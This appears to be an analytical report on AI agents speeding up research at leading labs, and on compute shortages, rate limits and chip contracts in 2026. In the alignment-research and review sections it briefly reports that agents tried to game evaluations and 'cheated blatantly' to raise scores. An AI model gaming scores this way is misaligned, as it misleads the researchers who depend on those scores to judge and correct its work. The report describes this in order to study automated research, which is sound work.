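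Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also notes that the index consists of easily verified tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement. If progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, an ordinary pace would now look fast.

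Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates in informal polls. Users of the newest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, but they don't necessarily contradict a doubling of the pace of research. If σ is 1 and computing power has a two-thirds weight, 12 times the labour speeds up research by a factor of 12^(1/3), or 2.3.

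### What more agents have done at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes more detail about how its researchers use agents. The agents' running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth at least 16. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of tokens a day at list prices.

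The agents also became more reliable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that from March to October, the share of tasks they completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that takes a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that takes four to eight hours. Running time grew 11-fold while success rates grew two- to threefold, which suggests that most of the growth in agents' work came from running more of them for longer. The comparison is loose because researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

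Success rates depend heavily on the kind of work:

| Task | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Naam uses OpenAI's figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks overstate AI progress. From June to October, the length of real tasks that agents inside OpenAI could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. Company work is messier than benchmark tasks, which need a clear test of success.

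OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These answers can be turned into a rough estimate of what the agents are worth:

- If 60% of the staff with agents get as much done as the full staff without them, the agents multiply each person's labour by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.
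- If a team with agents needs only 70% of its computing power, then with σ = 1 and a two-thirds weight on computing power, the agents multiply labour by 1 ÷ 0.7², or about 2.0.

By the same formula, either answer makes research only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. That is well below the pace METR found at Anthropic, but it fits OpenAI's benchmark record. On OpenAI's internal version of ECI, its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% more than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. OpenAI's average includes months when researchers made little use of agents, so the latest pace could be higher.

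The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that this coincided with wider use of agents and more computing power. The record alone does not show how many of the extra experiments researchers could have run on the same chips without agents.

### What a better model adds on a fixed task

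Tests that keep the task the same and change only the model show the effect of model quality more clearly. Anthropic asks each new model to make the same kind of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

METR's NanoGPT test also capped the budget, giving each of six models up to $10,000 to improve a training method that people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had plenty of money for further attempts, so running more copies of them would probably have achieved little. At an estimated $2,500 per 1%, people could have gained about 4% for the same $10,000.

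### Overnight experiments during the working day

OpenAI's account of its Ultrafast tier isolates the effect of speed unusually well because the fast and standard versions run the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. OpenAI reports that with Ultrafast they can fit several rounds into one working day. Each round can build on the previous round's results, which isn't possible when all the experiments run in one overnight batch.

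OpenAI doesn't say how many rounds fit into a day or how much sooner projects finish. The gain depends on how much of each round the model spends writing. Suppose a batch takes 12 hours and Ultrafast makes the model write 14 times as fast. To fit three rounds into eight hours, each must finish in 2 hours and 40 minutes, so writing must account for at least 84% of the original 12 hours. If training another model takes up half of the 12 hours, a round still takes 6.4 hours. The account is therefore most plausible for experiments in which GPT-5.6 Sol's own writing takes up most of the time, such as searching through data or testing agents on a set of tasks. Researchers also have to be there to read each result and choose the next step.

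### Agents that do alignment research

In an earlier study, from April 2026, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel for five days on a problem in alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. The problem was how to get a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one, and the copies shared their findings and code. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026) reports that they scored 97%, against 23% for human researchers. The work cost $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour, which implies roughly 800 hours of agent work. A single agent would have taken more than a month to work that many hours, though it might not have needed them all. The agents also tried to game the evaluation in four ways.

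A larger study followed in August. Anthropic's agents looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, in small open models. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods did better, closing 85% of the gap in safety scores on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had tested them on.

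The humans' eight-hour limit makes it hard to tell whether the agents had better ideas or more chances to test them. Anthropic found that the agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas than when they started from their own, which suggests that testing mattered more. The starting point may matter little when agents can try a method, read the score and revise it many times. Each of the ten failures had a benchmark, which many alignment problems lack.

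### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports this loss for the company's models, measured on its own code. The values are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. A loss of 0.91 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 raises that to about 47%.

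METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) finds that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

OpenAI attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models, which would be consistent with its role in research growing.

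Much of the factor of seven also comes from how slow progress was beforehand. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from reasoning and other training done after pretraining. If the company then refocused on pretraining, the loss would have fallen quickly even without help from AI. The post also mentions a concern that a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may distort the curve. The record is good evidence that pretraining has improved faster in 2026, but weak evidence that AI labour is the reason.

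### Mathematics and cryptography

The effect on output is much easier to see where results take little effort to check. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent annual pace is 16 times that record.

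Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade. The analysis therefore does not support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might need little more than a long search.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a better model started its series of groundbreaking results. The company had been giving open problems to its models for more than a year and could have run many copies of them, but these results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Once a model can solve such problems, however, a developer can run copies on many of them at once, which helps explain how so many results arrived within six months.

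In cryptography, Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the effort at 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

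The cost of $100,000 over 60 hours, or about $1,700 an hour, suggests that many copies worked on the problem in parallel. A single copy of GPT-6 Astra writing 50 tokens per second produces $9 worth of output an hour. Even if Mythos Preview cost several times as much per token and more of the bill was for input than output, it would probably take dozens of copies to cost $1,700 an hour. The two years of review are a poor measure of the time saved, because the reviewers had other work and nobody counted their hours.

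### Choosing what to pursue

Agents are much weaker when a project has no score to improve. In TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) that is unrelated to *TasteVal*, models pick the better of two proposals for safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the model's score is about 50% to 70%, so it may have been hardly better than guessing, which would get 50%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

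More copies could help if their mistakes were independent. A majority vote among 101 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would be right about 98% of the time. But research agents' errors are correlated, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* notes. If every copy prefers the same flawed proposal, the vote only makes the choice look more certain.

To test AI agents' judgement over a whole project, a Princeton-led team gave them the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, computing power and thousands of dollars in API credits. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The agents proposed some impressive directions but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data, and they gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day. Both finished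 with hours to spare and more than half of their API budget unspent, so more speed or more copies would not have solved the problem. Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches.

OpenAI researchers still credit people with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some of the solutions with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought people were still better at choosing ideas but was not at all sure how long that would last.

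### Reviewing results and waiting for people

Parallel agents can produce results faster than people can read them. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. If a researcher spent 15 minutes on each of 200 changes, one run would take 50 hours to review. Researchers who looked through the logs often misunderstood what had happened. The agents also sometimes cheated blatantly when told to raise a score, so trusting the final score was risky.

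Software for other sciences has the same bottleneck. In one of eight projects described in The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, agents combined 15 quality-control tools for genetic data into one program, and the running time on a large dataset fell from more than 15 hours to under 15 minutes. But across the projects, agents could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and much of the human effort moved from writing code to verifying results.

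Agents also lose time when they stop to ask questions. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who asked GPT-6.2 Astra to build a level for a video game. The model managed several subagents well, but two hours in, it was waiting for the developer to choose between two internal file names. If an agent stops with such a question soon after its user goes to bed, it loses most of the night, however fast it writes.

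At OpenAI's October success rate, a researcher who gives agents 16 tasks of four to eight hours each would have to step in on about ten. But agents have also removed some of the waiting for help. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, traffic has fallen on an internal channel where OpenAI's researchers used to ask colleagues for technical help, and one team has ended its support sessions because agents now do much of the debugging.

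## How developers ration capacity when demand exceeds it

An agent also stops working when its user's account reaches a limit or when the provider has no free chips. Both happened often in 2026, because demand for agents grew faster than companies could add capacity.

### How a rate limit works

A rate limit caps how much a customer may use in a given period. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists per-minute caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens for each class of model. Everyone in an organisation shares the same caps. The allowance refills continuously, so under a cap of 300,000 output tokens per minute, it regains 5,000 tokens every second until it is full. A customer can use a full allowance in a short burst, but can then use tokens only as fast as they refill.

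When a request exceeds a cap, the server rejects it with error 429 and usually gives the number of seconds to wait. OpenAI's *Rate limits* recommends waiting longer after each failure and adding a small random delay, so that programs don't all retry at once. Rejected requests also count towards OpenAI's limits, so continuously resending them doesn't work.

OpenAI can also refuse requests from a customer that is well under its caps. Once traffic reaches a million input tokens per minute, OpenAI advises customers to increase it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a customer needs two and a half hours to go from one million to 40 million, the limit of the highest standard tier, so it can't start a large group of agents all at once. A separate 503 error means the model itself is overloaded, whatever the customer's limits.

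Anthropic gives each member of a Team or Enterprise subscription one usage allowance per five hours and another per week, and chats and coding agents draw on both. A user who reaches either limit can wait for the reset or, if the organisation allows it, continue on paid usage credits.

Some companies limit the number of agents directly. Google's *Limits and Plans* limits the coding agent Jules to 3, 15 or 60 simultaneous tasks and 15, 100 or 300 tasks a day, depending on the plan. If each task takes half an hour, running 60 at once uses up the largest daily allowance in two and a half hours. The coding tool Cursor allows eight cloud agents at once on its Pro plan, according to *Clarification on Cloud Agent Limits*, a thread on the company's forum. At H Company, which sells agents that operate computers, a session over the limit waits in a queue until another one ends, unless the customer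 chooses to get an error immediately.

### How many agents fit under a cap

Suppose an agent works in 20-second steps. At each step it sends its whole record of 50,000 tokens, of which 2,500 are new. It then writes 500 tokens in ten seconds and waits ten seconds for a tool. Anthropic doesn't count cached input tokens toward its input cap, so only the new ones count. The table applies the caps for Fable 5 models in Anthropic's lowest standard tier.

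| | Cap per minute | One agent's use per minute | Agents that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4,000 | 3 | 1,333 |
| New input tokens | 500,000 | 7,500 | 66 |
| Output tokens | 100,000 | 1,500 | 66 |

The customer can run only as many agents as the strictest limit allows, which is 66. The next two tiers allow 200 and 533. Without caching, each agent would use 150,000 input tokens per minute, so the lowest tier would allow only three. Some providers count cached tokens in full toward the limit, and under that rule a combined cap of a million tokens per minute would allow six of these agents.

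Faster agents don't get around the cap. If the model wrote 2.5 times as fast, each step would take 14 seconds instead of 20, and only 46 agents would fit. Each would finish sooner, but together they would do the same amount of work. (Anthropic sets separate limits for fast mode on its Opus models.)

Monthly spending caps limit how long the agents can run. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, using the full 100,000 output tokens per minute costs $4 a minute. At that rate, the lowest tier's cap of $500 a month would last just over two hours, even if input were free. Anthropic notes that raising a spending limit does not lift a rate limit, so a customer may have to ask for increases to both.

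Companies usually need much less than this per employee, because their staff don't all use the model at once. Anthropic recommends 200,000 to 300,000 tokens per minute per user for teams of up to five, according to *How to Track Claude Code Usage, Costs, and Token Limits*. For 200 users, it suggests about 20,000 each, or 4 million in total. Agents make sharing capacity harder because they can all work at the same time. Anthropic estimates that teams of agents that plan before acting use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session. If all 200 users switched to such teams, the company would need about 28 million tokens per minute.

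### Price, queues and other ways to ration

Providers can also use price to spread demand. OpenAI charges half the standard price for work that can wait, which goes into a queue so that OpenAI can run it at quieter times. It charges twice the standard price for Fast mode, which was called Priority processing until 30 July. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* still promises a steadier speed even when demand peaks, so customers are paying partly to be less affected by other people's traffic.

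Developers also ration capacity with peak-hour rules. In late March, Anthropic tightened its subscription limits on weekdays from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time. It also temporarily doubled usage limits outside peak hours, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*.

A less visible method is to give users a smaller model unless they ask for a larger one. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim says ChatGPT automatically chooses a model for each question, so that a question about the weather doesn't use the most capable one. He also says Anthropic made its smaller Sonnet model a default. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Users who never change their settings may get worse answers without knowing why.

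When a service has very little capacity, the provider can choose its customers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* told applicants that "capacity is limited" and that OpenAI would select them based on workload fit and availability. tbreak names Podium, Basis and the trading firm Jane Street among the first customers. A provider can also withdraw a product, as OpenAI did with its video generator Sora.

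### Token demand against supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared its estimate that the world's inference capacity was growing 3.4 times a year with two signs of demand. The number of tokens Google processed and the estimated total for all providers had each grown about tenfold in a year. If demand and capacity started equal and kept growing at those rates, capacity would cover 34% of demand after one year and 12% after two.

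The level of demand is harder to estimate than its growth. Epoch AI started from the world's roughly 30 million software engineers and a survey in which 47% of developers used AI daily. It estimated that they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second if they used AI as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Nvidia's newest chips could supply about 6 billion per second for requests of typical coding-agent length. At the two growth rates, demand would overtake supply after four and a half months at the high end of the range and after more than three years at the low end.

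The high end relies on a report that some Apple engineers are allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which may be more than they actually use. Google's total includes short search summaries, which may come from small models. Epoch AI also notes that nobody outside the companies knows the mix of large and small models behind these totals, and that prices changed during the period.

Both growth figures count only tokens that providers served, which can't exceed what their chips can produce. If tokens grew tenfold while capacity for a model of fixed size grew only 3.4-fold, providers must have used spare chips, smaller models or more efficient methods. The tenfold growth is therefore a poor measure of demand for the largest models at a fixed price. But the counts also leave out requests that providers refused, so actual demand may have been higher than the counts show.

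Traffic on OpenAI's API also appears to have grown faster than world capacity. It rose from 6 billion tokens per minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Traffic thus increased by a factor of 2.5 in about five and a half months, while world capacity, at a growth rate of 3.4 times a year, would have increased by a factor of 1.75.

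### The shortage of spring 2026

Chip rents rose first. Renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for an hour cost $4.08 in April, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier. Customers who couldn't get new chips rented older ones. *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that the rent for an H100 had risen about 30% since November.

Anthropic had the most visible trouble. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April, and from mid-February its services often failed. In the 90 days to 8 April, the Claude API was available 98.95% of the time, or down for nearly 23 hours. Software companies typically promise 99.99%, which would have allowed 13 minutes of downtime. In April, outages averaged around 30 minutes a day, about twice the 90-day average.

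After Anthropic introduced its peak-hour rules, some of the heaviest users reported reaching their five-hour limit in 20 minutes. Anthropic also stopped some outside tools, including the agent software OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions. Cherny wrote that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully" and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers who used its own products and API.

OpenAI announced in March that it would close Sora, partly to free computing power for coding and business products. The app and website were due to go offline on 26 April and the API in September. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company was not pursuing some projects because it didn't have enough computing power.

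The shortage also affected companies that build on other developers' models. The coding tool Windsurf replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas in March. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, set new limits on its coding assistant Copilot on 10 April, citing rapid growth, intensive use and many simultaneous users. Ten days later it stopped accepting new Copilot subscriptions.

Suppliers could not increase production quickly. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, needs two to three years to build a new factory. The three large makers of high-bandwidth memory had already sold most of their 2026 output. The five largest buyers of data-centre equipment had tripled their annual investment since 2024, to more than $750 billion, while their hardware suppliers had raised their own investment by only half.

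### Changing limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and soon had to withdraw it because of US export controls. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, reports that the model returned on 1 July with a 50% usage limit, which the export controls do not explain.

The next change came with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. For one week, subscribers on the Pro plan and standard Team seats could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable models at no extra charge, according to menow.fr's *Claude Fable 5.2 arrive*. Once they reached that limit or the week ended, they had to pay with credits. Fable models also use up the allowance faster than other models.

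On 10 November, Anthropic said that faults had made its system deduct too much usage from some accounts. Exame's *Reset de uso do Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered all subscribers on four plans a free reset of their limits, available until 10 December. Some could claim up to four resets, including separate ones for Fable models. Some users had therefore reached their limits too early because of an accounting error rather than a shortage of chips. Anthropic did not disclose how many accounts were affected or for how long.

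### Prices and access at the end of 2026

By November, paying customers could get much more than in the spring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.1 Terra With 50% Lower API Pricing, And Improved Capabilities* describes an October release at half the price of GPT-5.6 Terra. thezvi writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic still recommends the smaller Opus 5.5 for most tasks.

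Fast tiers are also more widely available now. OpenAI offers Fast and Ultrafast modes to everyone who uses GPT-6 Astra through its API, though Ultrafast still has its own rate limits. Anthropic includes fast mode for Opus 5.5 in all its standard tiers, so customers no longer need to request access.

OpenAI's rate limits have risen mostly for small customers. Willison (2025), in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, reported that OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit in its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens per minute. That tier now gets a million for OpenAI's main models. The highest tier's limit is still 40 million, but customers now qualify after buying $500 of credit in total instead of $1,000.

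Chips remain scarce. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that rents for AI chips rose by 20% to 70% over the past year, and that start-ups' monthly bills are climbing even though each token costs less. In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that supply still lagged behind demand in the short term, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. He also warned that several chipmakers might be counting on the same orders from the same few customers. If so, the industry could have too many chips in a few years despite today's shortage.

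### Who has to wait

A researcher on a subscription can't get around a usage limit by running faster agents or more of them. If one agent uses up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, it can work about 7% of the time, or roughly an hour and a half a day, until it reaches the weekly limit. Four agents, or one agent using tokens four times as fast, would use up the same allowance in five minutes. To get more done, the researcher has to choose cheaper models, use fewer tokens per task or pay for more usage.

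A start-up that builds its product on another company's model also passes that company's outages on to its own customers. David Hsu, the founder of the software platform Retool, preferred Claude Opus 4.6 for his company's agent but switched to an OpenAI model because Anthropic's service kept going down.

A company that runs an open model on its own chips is less dependent on a provider, but it first has to get the chips. The Indian payments company Juspay does about 95% of its AI-assisted coding this way, according to Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups In A Bind* (2026). Its co-founder Sheetal Lalwani said Juspay didn't have enough chips and that suppliers had promised more in three to six months. Other founders described waits of three or four months, during which a whole engineering team may have little to do.

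A leading laboratory can put its own work first. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI's developers were already using Ultrafast to analyse logs when the company announced a limited preview of it. By mid-October, OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 worth of tokens a day. A customer in the lowest paid tier, which is capped at $500 a month, would need almost five months to buy that many. Even the highest standard tier, capped at $200,000 a month, would supply only about four such researchers. Larger customers can negotiate higher limits but have to pay for what they use, whereas the laboratory only has to decide how to divide its chips.

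Heim cites reports that about 60% of computing power at such companies went to research and development. A laboratory loses revenue on every chip it moves from customers to research, and Anthropic's outages drove some customers to competitors.

### Scarcity or pricing strategy

Some customers suspect that limits are mainly a way to make them pay more. If a subscriber who reaches a limit can continue immediately on paid credits, the provider evidently has chips available, and the limit is a matter of pricing. By this test, the limits on Fable models for Pro subscribers in November were largely about pricing.

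Flat-rate plans would need limits even if chips were plentiful. Heim points out that a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, which is not true of most internet services. Lalwani said subscription allowances had fallen to a fifth of their peak as providers tried to make the plans profitable. Providers also set limits for other reasons, as when Anthropic gives new accounts lower limits partly to prevent fraud.

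Cost recovery alone does not explain most of what happened in the spring. GitHub turned away new subscribers, OpenAI closed a product, and Anthropic's paying customers had outages that no surcharge would have prevented. Compute rents also rose in a market that the laboratories don't control. Limits were stricter on weekday mornings, and there would be no reason for that if they were meant only to recover costs.

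A company short of capacity doesn't have to limit usage, however, because it could raise prices until demand falls. Heim thinks companies have preferred limits so everyone can use their products, and they were also competing hard for users. The shortage forced them to turn some work away in the spring, and much of the burden fell on flat-rate subscribers because of the companies' pricing decisions.

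It is harder to tell how much of the shortage behind the limits remains in late 2026. A company that is short of chips has little reason to attract demand by cutting prices, unless its new models need fewer chips for the same work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.1 Terra completes tasks at about a third of its predecessor's cost, so the price cut is compatible with a continuing shortage. High rents and long waits for hardware suggest that the shortage continues, even though most customers can now buy more and faster tokens than they could in April.

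## Which developers can deploy at scale and how long the advantage lasts

A developer that runs short of chips turns customers away and keeps its own researchers waiting, so one with plenty of chips might be able to turn a small lead into a large one. The argument for this runs in a loop:

1. More chips let a developer serve more customers and run more copies of its models as researchers.
2. The customers bring in revenue, and the copies speed up research.
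3. Faster research leads to better and cheaper models, which attract more customers.
4. The revenue, and investors' hopes of more, pay for more chips.

OpenAI describes its strategy in similar terms. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar writes that more capable models lead to better products, which bring in more usage and help the company improve the whole system again. Anthropic relies even more on the research half of the loop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing as a plan for "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Both companies need investors to believe that their spending will pay for itself.

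### From chips to revenue

Anthropic told investors that demand has consistently exceeded its computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. More chips would therefore have brought in more revenue. But most of its recent growth came from earning more on each chip. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue rose 14-fold to $16.3 billion, while its spending on serving customers rose only 2.3-fold to $2.4 billion. Each dollar spent on serving brought in $1.14 in the earlier period and $6.84 in the later one. Better models, more efficient serving and high prices while computing power was scarce could all have contributed.

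A developer with more chips doesn't always earn more. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Yet Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in September and OpenAI's above $40 billion in July, though the two companies count revenue differently.

In May 2026, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, even agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to a competitor, Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the site at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. Anthropic could evidently earn more from those chips than SpaceXAI expected to earn by running its own models on them.

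### From revenue back to chips

Developers can finance computing infrastructure before they have the revenue to pay for it. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to these plans, much of which investors arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

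The largest part of the debt finances TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose can borrow $34.5 billion, buy racks of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom covers part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Broadcom takes this risk because it profits when developers use more TPUs. Most of the debt with Broadcom's support carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it carries 8.5%, partly because those lenders are repaid last.

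Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to limit the leading developers in the near term. The time it takes to obtain computing capacity is a tighter limit. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and even a signed contract does not guarantee that a data centre will open on schedule. Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, should have been complete in March 2026 but may not have full power until mid-2027. A plan to add nearly a gigawatt to the site fell through. A developer that leads by a few months may therefore lose its lead before the chips it ordered arrive. It can rent chips at short notice, but Anthropic says these typically cost more per unit.

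More efficient models increase capacity without this wait. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 and that the company preserved its margins. If Anthropic's costs fell as much as its prices, the same chips can now complete about 1.7 times as many tasks.

### From chips to faster research

The best evidence that copies speed up research at a leading developer is METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration it found at Anthropic. Figures from Anthropic's prospectus also support this. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But Anthropic's pace of progress on benchmarks only about doubled, so most of the extra code did not lead to faster progress.

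A moderate lead in research chips may matter less than how well a developer uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research and development in 2025. Anthropic's spending that year suggests that it used about 60% of its chips, or roughly 700,000, for such work. Yet OpenAI does not appear to have gained more than Anthropic. By OpenAI's own version of the capability index, its models have improved only slightly faster than the earlier industry trend. This evidence is limited because the two companies' measurements cover different periods, and two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

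### How much computing power each developer has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column compares the estimates with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
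|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38% of the total. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open models, recommendation systems, image generators and much else. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, the world total falls to 12 million and the five's share rises to about half.

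The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI's is the most reliable because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres use. The main figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors. Google says only that about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud business, so estimating DeepMind's share involves a good deal of guesswork.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use.

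OpenAI has quadrupled its computing power each year, and the world total roughly tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world total and keep quadrupling their computing power while the total keeps tripling, they will hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the world's chip production. To keep quadrupling, they would then need the world's spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

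### Contracts for future capacity

Anthropic's largest contracts show how it intends to grow:

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | about $161 billion | five-year leases | only if there is a default |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | at least $114.5 billion | 2026–2033 | no, and it owes the minimum regardless of use |
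| Amazon | Trainium and others | at least $110 billion | 2026–2036 | no, and it owes the minimum regardless of use |
| Nscale and Lambda | Nvidia | about $86 billion | into 2033 and 2034 | only in limited cases |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | at least $44.9 billion | 2026–2033 | only if Microsoft fails to deliver or breaks the contract |

By November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. In September, CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported $518 billion in commitments to six partners, and Anthropic could not avoid paying about 80% of that.

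Parekh reports that OpenAI forecasts spending about $750 billion on computing through 2030 and plans to have 30 gigawatts of capacity by then. Anthropic signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts between October 2025 and September 2026. About half of its $900.9 billion in commitments falls due through 2030, so OpenAI's spending over that period would be roughly 1.7 times as much, although this compares a forecast with existing commitments.

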